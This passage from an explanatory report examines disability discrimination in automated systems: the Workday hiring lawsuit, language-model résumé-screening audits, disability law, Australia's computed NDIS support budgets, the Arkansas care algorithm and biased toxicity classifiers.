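One of the plaintiffs who joined him, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. On 6 March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim because it contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, but let Hughes try again (HR Dive, 2026). Three weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new version, alleging that the tools took account of gaps in employment, medical leave, and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The plaintiffs said these proxies for disability are common among people with conditions such as cancer and asthma.

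A model could pick up such a proxy without anyone intending it. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Of the 200 who have been seriously ill, 80 have a gap of more than six months on their résumés, as do 180 of the other 1,800. The firm's recruiters have usually passed over people with such gaps, and a model trained on their decisions rejects everyone who has one. It therefore rejects 40% of the people who have been seriously ill and 10% of everyone else, although it has no record of anyone's health. Of the 260 people it rejects, 180 have not been seriously ill, so a recruiter who glanced through the rejected applications would probably not notice the pattern.

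Deleting the gap from the model's inputs might not help, because it can be inferred from the start and end dates of each job. Deleting the dates too would hide how much experience applicants have. An employer could instead instruct the model to ignore gaps, or check that two résumés get the same score when they differ only in whether they have a gap. Either technical fix might work well for this proxy.

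Workday denies the claims. After the latest ruling, a spokesperson told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That does not answer Hughes's argument, since a tool could treat unbroken employment as a qualification. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. If the plaintiffs are right, training on a workforce that has already lost people to illness would lead the model to favour candidates without employment gaps.

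On 22 June 2026 Lin let Hughes's revised claim go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a commentary for employers by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a fairly narrow ruling. Workday had argued that the permission to amend did not cover a new theory about proxies for physical disability, and Lin held that it did. HR Dive focuses more on the substance and reports that Lin thought the new facts had strengthened the claim. On either reading, Hughes can now try to prove that Workday's tools used signs of illness against her, but the court has not found that they did.

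The case is still at an early stage for disabled applicants. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, with proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that its customers choose which features to switch on and decide whom to reject. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

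An employer can also learn about a disability by giving applicants a test that works much like a diagnosis. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, a test that its maker, Criteria, says measures emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions, a task the ACLU says closely resembles clinical testing for autism. American law forbids employers to ask about disability or require a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. If the agency decides that Emotify is such an examination, adjusting the scores so that autistic people pass as often as everyone else would not make it lawful, because employers may not give the test at all at that stage. Colin Killick, who heads the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, says employers routinely reject well-qualified autistic people over eye contact and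 small talk, which have nothing to do with the work.

### Testing résumé screeners

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a vendor's hiring software, but anyone can give two résumés to a general-purpose language model and ask which is better. Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington did this in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). They made six copies of a team member's real résumé, which was about ten pages long, and added four items to each copy: a scholarship, an award, a seat on a diversity panel and membership of a student organisation. These items referred to disability in general in one copy, and to autism, blindness, cerebral palsy, deafness or depression in each of the others.

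The researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, to rank each copy against the original for a real research job, and ran each comparison ten times. The copies differed only in listing extra achievements, so a sensible recruiter would rank them first or, at worst, rate them about equal to the original. GPT-4 ranked them first in only about a quarter of the 60 trials. Some of its explanations relied on stereotypes. For example, it described the résumé with an autism leadership award as placing less emphasis on leadership.

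They then customised the chatbot with written instructions to avoid ableism and to follow principles of disability justice and diversity. This version ranked the altered résumés first in 37 of the 60 trials, but the improvement was uneven. The résumé that mentioned depression came first in two trials out of ten, the same as before, and the one that mentioned autism came first in three.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could count an honour against an applicant because the honour was connected with disability. It cannot show how often this happened to real applicants, because all 60 trials used one job advertisement and versions of one academic résumé. Ten trials per version are also too few to rank the disabilities with confidence.

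The instructions were a technical fix that used the language of disability justice. They improved the rankings but gave no disabled person authority over the job, the criteria or the decision to let a chatbot rank people. Berne's 2015 complaint about adding the word "justice" to existing services without changing the process applies here. However, Glazko and colleagues were testing whether instructions could reduce a measured bias, and they partly succeeded.

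In the 2025 audit *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection*, Kamruzzaman and Kim imitated the form that invites job applicants to state whether they are disabled. Among candidates with the same background and qualifications, language models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability. They were also less likely to pick candidates who declined to answer. People often advise disabled applicants to protect themselves by leaving the question blank, but these results suggest that this would not work if the form reached the model. Employers can easily prevent this particular harm by keeping the form away from the software.

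In *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues tested six models on 2,820 hiring scenarios in which candidates differed by disability, gender, nationality and caste. They looked at what the models wrote about candidates as well as whom they preferred. Responses about disabled candidates contained significantly more of the harms the researchers were looking for, such as treating someone as an inspiration or a token. Some of these harms increased sharply when the candidate was also disadvantaged by gender or caste. A recruiter might read a patronising description of such a candidate before shortlisting them, and a comparison of pass rates would not detect this.

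GPT-4 is now several generations old, so Glazko's numbers should not be used to estimate how current models behave. The method is still useful. A tester could investigate Hughes's theory by submitting pairs of résumés that are identical except for a nine-month gap, without anyone having to disclose an illness.

### Why the law does not aim at equal rates

For most characteristics, such as race and sex, British equality law forbids two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of the characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Group fairness is connected to indirect discrimination because both involve comparing groups. Binns and Kirkham argue that comparing groups is not enough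 for disability, because the law gives disabled people further rights that such comparisons cannot capture.

The most important protection is the right to reasonable adjustments. If an employer's rule, its premises or the lack of an aid puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, the employer must take reasonable steps to remove the disadvantage. The employer is responsible for finding those steps. An adjustment can be reasonable even if it is expensive or has only some prospect of working, so a large software company would find it hard to justify refusing a captioner for one interview.

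The employer may, however, choose which adjustment to make. Intuit's offer of subtitles in place of a captioner could have been adequate under British law if the subtitles had been available and had worked. Courts have even accepted moving an employee to another job against their will. A British tribunal might have accepted Intuit's decision to take D.K. off the phones because its software could not follow her, even though Intuit left the software unchanged.

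The law also allows employers to treat disabled people better than others. An employer that favours women over men, or men over women, will usually break the law, but it is not direct discrimination to treat a disabled person more favourably than someone who is not disabled. In a 2004 case, Britain's highest court explained that disability law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". In the United States, people without disabilities likewise cannot sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act over an employer's decision to favour a disabled person.

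An employer could therefore offer an interview to every disabled applicant who meets the basic requirements. A hiring model that hides disability from the employer, or applies an identical procedure to everyone in the name of fairness, would make this harder. Data protection law may also restrict the use of information about someone's disability in an automated decision, even when equality law in practice requires it.

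British law also offers a protection that closely fits the proxy cases. An employer may not treat someone unfavourably because of "something arising in consequence of" a disability unless it can justify doing so. The disability need not be the main cause, and no comparison with a non-disabled person is required. Suppose a woman with Hughes's medical history applied for a job in Britain, and software rejected her because of the months she had spent in treatment. The gap would be the "something", and the employer would have to justify counting it against her. But this protection applies only if the employer knew, or should have known, that she was disabled. If the software rejected her before any human saw her application, the employer could have a defence even though her illness had effectively led to the rejection.

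These duties are very different from a requirement of equal pass rates. An employer that passes 50% of disabled applicants and 50% of everyone else, but refused to give a Deaf applicant captions, has met a group fairness target and may well have broken the law. A second employer passes 40% of disabled applicants and 50% of everyone else, and has made every adjustment that anyone needed. It has missed the target but may have done nothing unlawful, provided that it can justify whatever in its process still puts disabled people at a disadvantage. If it lowered the pass mark for disabled applicants to close the gap, some of the people who benefited might never have faced a barrier.

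American law also lets an individual bring a claim without a group comparison. The ACLU relies on rules against tests that screen out, or tend to screen out, someone who is deaf, and on a requirement that tests measure a person's skills instead of the effects of a disability. D.K. can argue that her interview broke these rules without showing that Deaf applicants as a group did badly. So Binns and Kirkham are right that equal group rates are a poor target for disability, but this does not settle whether anyone can do without group rates.

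### Whether anyone can prove exclusion without statistics

Mobley's hundred rejections justify an investigation, but by themselves they cannot show that his disability, age or race was the reason. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruitment software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application were equally likely to succeed, about one person in 2,700 would be turned down 100 times in a row by chance. Real applicants differ widely in their qualifications, so such runs of rejections are probably more common than that.

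A defender of group fairness can point out that employers can always explain away one rejection, but a consistent difference across thousands of applicants is harder to dismiss. British law does not require statistics to prove indirect discrimination, and a claimant must show that a rule disadvantages a group but need not explain why. But when nobody outside a company can see how its software works, statistics may be the only practical way to show the disadvantage.

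The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have had trouble getting those numbers. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that other companies also have lawyers direct their bias testing to keep it confidential. The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, though some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to disclose its official reports on the diversity of its own workforce, but the standard federal report covers only race and sex, not disability.

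Workday now uses the lack of data in its defence. It points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity may not show that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection are likely to have been rejected by both sorts of employer. A fairer test would compare outcomes for disabled and non-disabled applicants, including those who got jobs, at employers with and without the features.

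Even with complete records, non-disclosure can hide much of the effect. Suppose 10,000 people take an online test and 1,000 of them are disabled. Only 200 disclose this, and the employer gives them the adjustments they need. The other 800 take the test without adjustments.

| Applicants | Number | Pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, disclosed | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Disabled, did not disclose | 800 | 210 | 26% |
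| Not disabled | 9,000 | 4,500 | 50% |

Overall, 30% of disabled applicants pass, 20 percentage points below the rate for everyone else. But the auditor can identify only the 200 who disclosed, and has to count the other 800 as non-disabled. The auditor therefore compares a 45% pass rate among those who disclosed with 48% among everyone counted as non-disabled. The gap seems to be 3 points, and the employer may conclude that its test is nearly fair because it accommodated the people who asked. An anonymous survey that employers could not link to individual applicants might encourage more people to disclose, though applicants would have to trust that it was anonymous.

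Group statistics are therefore more necessary than a pure accommodation approach suggests, but less reliable than a fairness audit requires. Tests with paired résumés avoid the problem of disclosure, because the tester decides what each résumé reveals. They can show that a tool penalises an employment gap or an award, and the finding applies to every applicant who has one. Counting the people who missed out on jobs as a result still requires the employers' records. Paired résumés also would not have uncovered missing subtitles.

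Binns and Kirkham acknowledge that relying on individual claims has a serious weakness, because disabled people have to enforce the law themselves, often without a lawyer. In Britain, businesses that serve the public must anticipate the needs of disabled customers they have never met, but an employer's duty to adjust begins only when it knows, or should know, about a particular person's disability. An applicant who does not realise that software is counting a gap against her has no reason to ask for an adjustment. D.K. knew how to ask because she already worked at Intuit, but an outside applicant who received the same email might not have known where to write.

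Public enforcement in the United States has also weakened. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, HR Dive reports, although the underlying laws still apply. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact claims (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*), though private plaintiffs can still bring them. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools, but the audits need only compare applicants by race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool could pass while excluding nearly every disabled applicant.

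The evidence needed depends on the complaint. Hughes alleges that software penalised a pattern in her working life, which will be hard to prove without either the employers' data or a chance to test the tools. D.K.'s complaint about captions requires neither. If her account is right, Intuit could have checked the problem when she first raised it in 2023 by asking a Deaf member of its accessibility team to take a HireVue interview.

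## Australia's computed disability support budgets

A disabled Australian who needs help to get out of bed usually depends on one public programme, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), whereas a job applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply to another employer. From April 2027, the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, plans to set people's budgets using a standard interview and a fixed method of calculation. Supporters expect people with similar needs to get similar budgets. Opponents fear that nobody will be able to correct a budget that is plainly wrong for the person who receives it.

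### The scheme and the government's case

In 2013, Australia passed a law creating the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with a permanent and significant disability. Each participant's plan has a budget, which may cover support workers, therapy, a wheelchair or changes to a bathroom. There were 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Until now, participants have largely relied on reports from health professionals to ask for a particular level of funding, as SBS explains.

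An independent review in 2023 found this planning process inconsistent and inequitable. It recommended that the agency assess everyone's needs more consistently and base budgets on the results. If two planners can set different budgets from the same file, a person's budget depends partly on which planner they get. Families who can pay for a persuasive private report can also gain an advantage. The NDIA's *a new way of planning* promises less need for expensive reports, longer plans, and budgets that participants can spend more flexibly.

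The government also wants to slow the scheme's growth. Spending rose by 22% in 2022–23 and was still rising by 11.3% a year in March 2026, against a target of 8%. The reforms in the 2026 budget would reduce the growth in spending by A$37.8 billion over four years, although the total would keep rising. The health minister, Mark Butler, expects about 600,000 participants by the end of the decade instead of more than 900,000.

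Many of these savings depend on tighter eligibility and a new ministerial power to cut funding for community activities and skills training, not on how the agency calculates a budget. Butler said the changes to community funding would reduce average spending per plan from about A$31,000 to A$26,000. The minister can use this power on plans written by human planners, so a woman may lose funding for her weekly trip to choir practice because of a budget decision rather than an algorithm.

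### From interview to budget

Under a law from 2024, the agency must work out each new budget by applying a method set in rules to a report on the person's needs. The fullest description of the process is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August. It has six main steps:

1. An NDIA assessor interviews the participant about daily life. The core questions cover 12 areas, including mobility, self-care, communication and mental health, and the assessor records how often the person needs support and how much. The questions come from a modified version of I-CAN version 6, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, which the disability sector has used in various versions for over 20 years.
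2. The assessor fills in a questionnaire about the person's circumstances, such as living arrangements, work, equipment, and unpaid help from family and friends.
3. Some participants have further assessments on particular subjects, such as epilepsy, hearing equipment or home modifications. There are 23 of these, and most require reports from health professionals.
4. The assessor checks the information with the participant and writes a report. Rules convert the answers into the types of support that the person needs.
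5. The budget method works out an amount for each type of support and adds them up.
6. Another NDIA employee, the delegate, reviews the report and the budget and approves the plan.

The method treats different types of support differently.

| Type of support | How the method would set the funding |
|---|---|
| Help at home | Hours that follow from the assessed needs, with a deduction for unpaid help |
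| Community activities | A default amount for everyone who is eligible |
| Behaviour support | One of several set levels |
| Manual wheelchair | Possibly a standard market price |
| Complex home modifications | Quotes from suppliers |

Planners currently have discretion over how much someone gets for community activities, which the default amount would remove. In return, participants could move money between eight of the 18 types of support, and people in remote places would get an adjustment for higher costs.

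For help at home, the calculation in simplified form is:

weekly funding = (assessed hours − hours of unpaid help) × hourly price

Suppose an assessor finds that a man needs 20 hours of help a week and that his mother can provide six of them. At A$70 an hour, he would get funding for the other 14 hours, or A$980 a week. If the assessor decides that his mother can provide ten hours, the man's funding would fall to A$700. The arithmetic is the same for everyone, but A$280 a week depends on the assessor's judgement of how much his mother can do. The published outline says the deduction will reflect how frequent and durable the unpaid help is, but it doesn't explain how an assessor should judge whether a 70-year-old mother's help is durable.

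### What kind of algorithm this is

In the published outline, people enter answers to fixed questions, and rules convert those answers into money. Nothing in the outline suggests a machine-learning model, which in hiring might learn from past decisions to reject people with employment gaps. This makes a budget easier to check, since a participant's advocate could in principle use the report and the rules to redo the calculation by hand.

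The advocate would need the rules, but the August paper left out the most important ones. It did not explain how answers about frequency become hours of support, how large the default amounts are, how much unpaid help the method deducts, or where the cut-offs between funding levels lie. The department said it would give details of the calculations later in 2026, after more testing, and would release drafts of all eight rules.

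Disability organisations had already complained about this. An earlier consultation ran from January to March 2026 without the draft rules for the assessment or the budget. *New Framework Planning Rules* (Hall, 2026), the submission from the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, has a section on what the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had not released. In its report on the consultation, *NDIS Rules* (2026), the department accepts that respondents could comment only on how the rules were meant to operate, not on how they would work in practice. The government then postponed the start of the new system from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027. Adults will move to it first, and the department expects to finish the transition by December 2030.

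Senior staff in the agency's technology division also warned that the policy design was in chaos and that the original July start was at critical risk, according to a report on internal documents by the news site Crikey, cited in Barrett's *AI in the NDIS*.

The agency has said the new process "is not an automated system", because trained assessors carry out the interviews. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) reject that description in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, arguing that a human reduces automation "only if the human has real power over the outcome". By that standard, whether the process is automated depends mainly on what the delegate may do with a budget that looks wrong.

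### Who can change the amount

In November 2025, the agency gave several hundred staff in Queensland an internal briefing on the new system. Lyons (2025) described the briefing in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, published in Guardian Australia on 3 December. At present, software suggests a package of supports and staff can amend it. A director told staff that under the new system the computed budget would be "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for a new one, but could not change the amount.

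The agency has replied that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" will always approve plans. This is compatible with what the director said, because someone can approve a budget without being able to change it. The August consultation paper keeps the same arrangement. Delegates check that reports are complete and follow the rules, and they can arrange a new assessment if a participant objects, but the paper doesn't mention a power to change the budget figure.

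A replacement assessment can correct a wrong answer. If the first assessor recorded that a man can dress himself when he can't, a second interview should catch the error and the budget will rise. But if the method leaves out something that matters to him, a second assessor will ask the same questions, get the same answers and produce the same budget.

The assessors' skill therefore matters a great deal. Staff at the briefing heard that a background in a health profession such as occupational therapy would be "highly desirable but not mandatory". The Centre for Disability Studies, which helped develop I-CAN, normally accredits only clinicians, nurses and certain other specialists, and considers anyone else case by case. The agency says its assessors will complete a training and accreditation programme developed with the centre and the University of Melbourne.

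According to the same briefing, participants would also get less from an appeal. A participant who disagrees with a plan can ask the agency for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which at present can change the plan itself. The agency's lawyers had advised that under the new system the tribunal could only order the agency to do another assessment, and could not ask an outside expert to do one. The agency says that participants keep the right to go to the tribunal, which is true but omits the new limits on what the tribunal could do. People with Disability Australia (PWDA), a national organisation of disabled people, reproduces a joint statement in *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, in which disability organisations objected to both the automation and the narrower appeal.

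In the year to June 2025, participants brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal, 76% more than the year before, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. These figures reflect badly on the planners whom the new method would replace, but they also show how much the participants who appealed needed a tribunal that could fix a plan. They don't show how often planners get budgets wrong overall, because fewer than one participant in 100 appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so.

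### The law of August 2026

Parliament passed a further law on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The 2024 law had already created the new way of setting budgets. The 2026 law added powers to automate decisions and restricted requests for a new plan.

Brennan and colleagues examined the automation powers in the bill that the government introduced in May. The bill would let the agency's chief executive use computer programs for decisions that involve discretion or judgement, which, as far as they knew, was unprecedented in Australian law. They argued that a computer can easily check whether someone's name is on a list of citizens, but deciding whether that person is at risk of poverty requires someone to weigh individual circumstances, and fixed categories deal badly with unusual cases.

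The bill also let the minister extend automation to other decisions without a new act of Parliament. The chief executive could replace a computer's wrong decision but could not delegate that power to staff. Brennan and colleagues expected backlogs because the scheme had more than 770,000 participants, and they noted that the chief executive would have no duty to consider a request. They wanted ordinary officers to be able to correct decisions, and they wanted automated decisions to carry the same right to an outside appeal on the merits as decisions made by a person.

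The government described its purpose more modestly, as using computers for administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. It accepted some changes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review in 2029. Seven days is enough time to read the details but hardly enough to test a system or get it changed. By the time of the review, the agency will have been moving people onto computed budgets for about two years.

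Participants can now ask for an early reassessment of their plan only if there has been a significant and lasting change in their abilities and support needs, or in their living, education, work or informal support arrangements. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes a late amendment that dropped the requirement that the change be unexpected. If the agency has not decided within 90 days, the request legally counts as refused, so that the participant can seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely. But a woman whose budget was too low from the start may have had no change to report. She would have to challenge the original decision, and how much that helps depends on what the tribunal can order.

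People with Disability Australia condemned the law on the day it passed. abilityNEWS reported that the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, welcomed some of the late protections but warned that wider automation could repeat the conditions that produced Robodebt. Robodebt was an automated scheme that sent hundreds of thousands of Australians unlawful demands to repay welfare benefits. The NDIS method differs in that it calculates support budgets, and the law now provides for the use of computers. The comparison is fairest in that both systems leave it to the person with the least information to notice a mistake and prove it.

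### Alike on paper

Justice requires treating like cases alike, and the present system often fails to do so. But people are never alike in every respect, so a fair system has to compare them in the respects that matter. The new method compares them by their answers on a form. If the form omits something that affects how much help people need, the method will consistently treat people with different needs as if their needs were the same.

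Suppose two women each tell an assessor that they need help with washing, dressing and meals every day. Ana's needs are steady. Beth's condition flares up about one week in four, and during those weeks she needs three times as much help. The form records how much support each woman needs in a typical week.

| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed in an ordinary week | 14 | 14 |
| Hours needed in a bad week | 14 | 42 |
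| Average hours needed per week | 14 | 21 |
| Hours in the computed budget | 14 | 14 |

An auditor who checks whether people with the same answers get the same budget will find nothing wrong, but Beth is still a third short of the help she needs. Over four weeks she needs 84 hours and has 56. The money for help at home is flexible, so she could save hours in good weeks for bad ones, but the total would still be too low. Interviewing her again during a bad week might give her 42 hours every week, twice her average need.

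A planner with discretion could have listened to Beth and given her 21 hours. Another might have given her ten, or given Ana 20 because Ana's doctor writes good letters. Computed budgets replace these varying errors with ones that fall on the same kinds of people every time. Consistent errors are easier to find and fix, because an agency that learns of the problem can add a question about bad weeks and help everyone in Beth's position at once. Until it does, everyone in her position gets too little support, and no planner can make an exception.

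Adding the question would be a good technical fix, but anticipating every such question is harder. Someone with Beth's condition would probably have thought of this one immediately, which is a practical reason to give disabled people a say in designing the form. For needs the form doesn't cover, the agency could let delegates depart from the computed amount if they give written reasons, and publish how often they do so and for whom. This would bring back some inconsistency, but the agency could learn from the records which questions were missing.

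Budgets can also be consistent but too small. If the government cut the hours for every level of need by 10%, people with the same answers would still get the same budget. The 2026 law requires the agency to consider the scheme's sustainability and equity between participants when it decides what support is reasonable and necessary. Disability organisations would find it easier to trust the promise of fairness if they could see the figures used to convert needs into hours, since a small change in them could save a lot of money without the government announcing a cut.

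### What people told the department

The consultation in early 2026 drew 1,518 responses, 1,201 of them from individuals. More than half of the individuals said they were disabled, and nearly half were NDIS participants. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so the responses cannot be used to estimate how common each opinion is among participants. The department's report also gives few numbers for particular concerns.

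Many respondents welcomed the aim of improving planning, and some described how inconsistent decisions under the present system had harmed them and their families. Their worries about the new system resemble Beth's problem. Some feared that an assessor would see them on a good day. Others said that people may mask the effects of their disability or be unable to explain them in an interview. They suggested spreading the assessment over several sessions and accepting diaries or videos as evidence, which would help with fluctuating conditions.

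Respondents also wanted to see the report before the agency set the budget, and wanted it to include the evidence, the weight given to each factor and any adjustments. Some asked for the raw scores. The August paper partly meets these requests. The assessor will go over the information with the participant, who will receive a copy of the report, but nobody could recalculate the budget from the report alone.

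Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents broadly supported the intention but doubted that one standard interview would capture their lives. Some feared that assessors would mistake cultural obligations to relatives for unlimited capacity to provide care. In the formula for help at home, that mistake would increase the deduction for unpaid help, so people with the strongest family ties could lose the most paid support. Respondents asked the department to treat unpaid help as voluntary and limited.

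They asked for more than a human to replace the computer. Many wanted assessors with health training or equivalent expertise in disability, an independent review, and respect for lived experience. The disabled participants in *Automating Misrecognition* also asked for that respect.

The NDIA says more than 100 events involving 7,000 participants, relatives, providers and others have helped shape the changes. None of this consultation gave disabled people the power to refuse the method or set the amounts. Under disability justice, the people most affected would lead, but the government has offered them a chance to comment and help with testing.

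### Whether the assessment works

The consultation paper calls the assessment method "structured, reliable and independently validated". Amaze (2026), an autism organisation in Victoria, said in March that nobody had yet tested the proposed tool for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. Brennan and colleagues cite similar reports about other types of disability.

Both statements could be true, because validation can refer to several things. A tool is reliable if two assessors who interview the same person record the same answers, and valid if those answers reflect the support the person needs. Even a reliable and valid tool doesn't guarantee a budget that will buy enough support, because that also depends on how the answers are converted to hours and dollars. I-CAN's long history may support claims about the original instrument for the people it was tested on, but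 it cannot validate the modified version, the new questionnaire and an unfinished budget method for everyone in the scheme.

The department's paper does not cite a validation study or give results for any type of disability. It reports that the agency is running mock assessments with participants to check whether the amounts are appropriate. The criticism is therefore a reasonable demand for evidence, though it doesn't prove that the tool fails autistic people. Amaze was writing before the government announced the delay, which allows more time for testing.

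An average result from the mock assessments could hide the worst shortfalls, as average error rates can in speech recognition. If 90 of the people tested are like Ana and ten are like Beth, the method gives them together 1,400 of the 1,470 hours a week they need, within 5% of the right total. The agency would need to compare computed budgets with careful individual assessments, publish the differences by type of disability, and focus particularly on the largest shortfalls. Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS researcher quoted by the Parliamentary Library, welcomed the move towards assessing need but said its success would depend on the tools and, crucially, on the professionals using them.

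Australia already has a similar arrangement in aged care. Since July 2024, the health department has used an assessment tool to set funding packages for older people, and assessors must accept its results. Brennan and colleagues report 834 requests for review by March 2026 and a 50% rise in demand for advocacy. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, has opened an investigation. The requests don't give an error rate without the number of assessments, but they are a reason to decide who may correct a result before extending the approach to the NDIS.

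### Arkansas

Arkansas has already been through a dispute over computed support. The state pays for carers to help disabled and older people on low incomes live at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and allotted hours to each group. Like the planned Australian method, it used fixed rules and did not learn from data.

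Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. The programme paid for help with tasks such as getting out of bed and using the toilet. The nurse who assessed her could not override the result.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood and other people whose hours the state had cut. The state had been using an algorithm's results to decide people's care. Because lawyers were able to question how the system worked, the lawsuit exposed two serious mistakes. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that failed to account for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours.

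Those people badly needed the code corrected, but that technical fix could not deal with every problem. One assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. The answer was accurate in a sense, and the software would have processed it correctly, but it left out the most important fact about his mobility. A nurse with discretion over the hours could have taken the amputation into account.

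In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The following May, a trial judge struck down the rule behind it because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The decision meant that the state had to tell people clearly what it was doing before making such a large change to their care. It did not establish that the algorithm was unfair or that a human must set people's hours, and Arkansas later adopted another assessment system.

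Australia has given far more notice than Arkansas did, with two consultations and a delay of several months. It could also find coding errors before anyone loses support, if it publishes the calculations early enough for outsiders to test them on real cases. But Dobbs's lawyers could go to a court with the power to stop the cuts. If the advice NDIA staff heard in 2025 still holds when the new rules take effect, an Australian in her position could persuade the tribunal that her budget was wrong and get only another interview by the same agency, using the same form.

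## Language and image models: who decides what is ableist

People can check an Australian support budget against the help its recipient needs, but there is no similar standard for whether a sentence or picture is ableist, so developers have to rely on somebody's judgement. They can't avoid the question, because websites use software to find abusive comments, and chatbots and image generators now produce their own portrayals of disabled people.

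### Harmless sentences with high toxicity scores

Many websites help decide which comments to remove by using a toxicity classifier, a program that scores comments by how rude or hateful they seem. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives scores from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, while "I am a blind person" scored 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

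Their main experiment had less dramatic results. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that American guidelines recommend raised the toxicity score by an average of only 0.007, while phrases that the guidelines discourage raised it by 0.057. The effect was stronger for some types of disability, even with recommended phrases. In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that sentiment and toxicity models treat disability terms as negative without good reason.

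A likely explanation is the training data, which consist of comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. In one large public collection, labellers marked 21% of the 4,889 comments about mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The comments about mental illness were also unusually likely to mention homelessness, guns and drugs. A model trained on them can learn to treat the words "mental illness" themselves as a sign of toxicity. The collection had fewer than 100 comments about each other type of disability, too few for Hutchinson and colleagues to analyse.

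Disabled people are more likely than others to write about disability, so these errors would harm them most. A website that removes comments automatically could delete their posts. If human moderators check high-scoring comments last, disabled people would wait longer for their posts to appear. Some sites ask writers to reconsider comments that seem toxic, and these sites could tell a woman that mentioning her own illness is offensive.

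The usual correction is to rebalance the training data. To bring the toxic share of comments about mental illness down to 8%, developers could add about 8,000 harmless ones, or count each of the 3,859 harmless ones they already have about three times. Either fix should weaken the link between words about mental illness and toxicity. New comments would probably work better, because giving the old ones more weight could also reinforce their emphasis on guns and homelessness.

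Toxicity classifiers had earlier tended to flag harmless remarks, but a later test found that they underrated ableist ones. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others, mostly from social media. On a ten-point scale, 130 disabled people gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.1, while Perspective and two other commercial classifiers gave them averages between 3.3 and 4.0. The classifiers also scored the other 25 comments lower than disabled people did. The test therefore showed no sign of the earlier tendency, though 25 comments, some unrelated to disability, are too few to rule it out.

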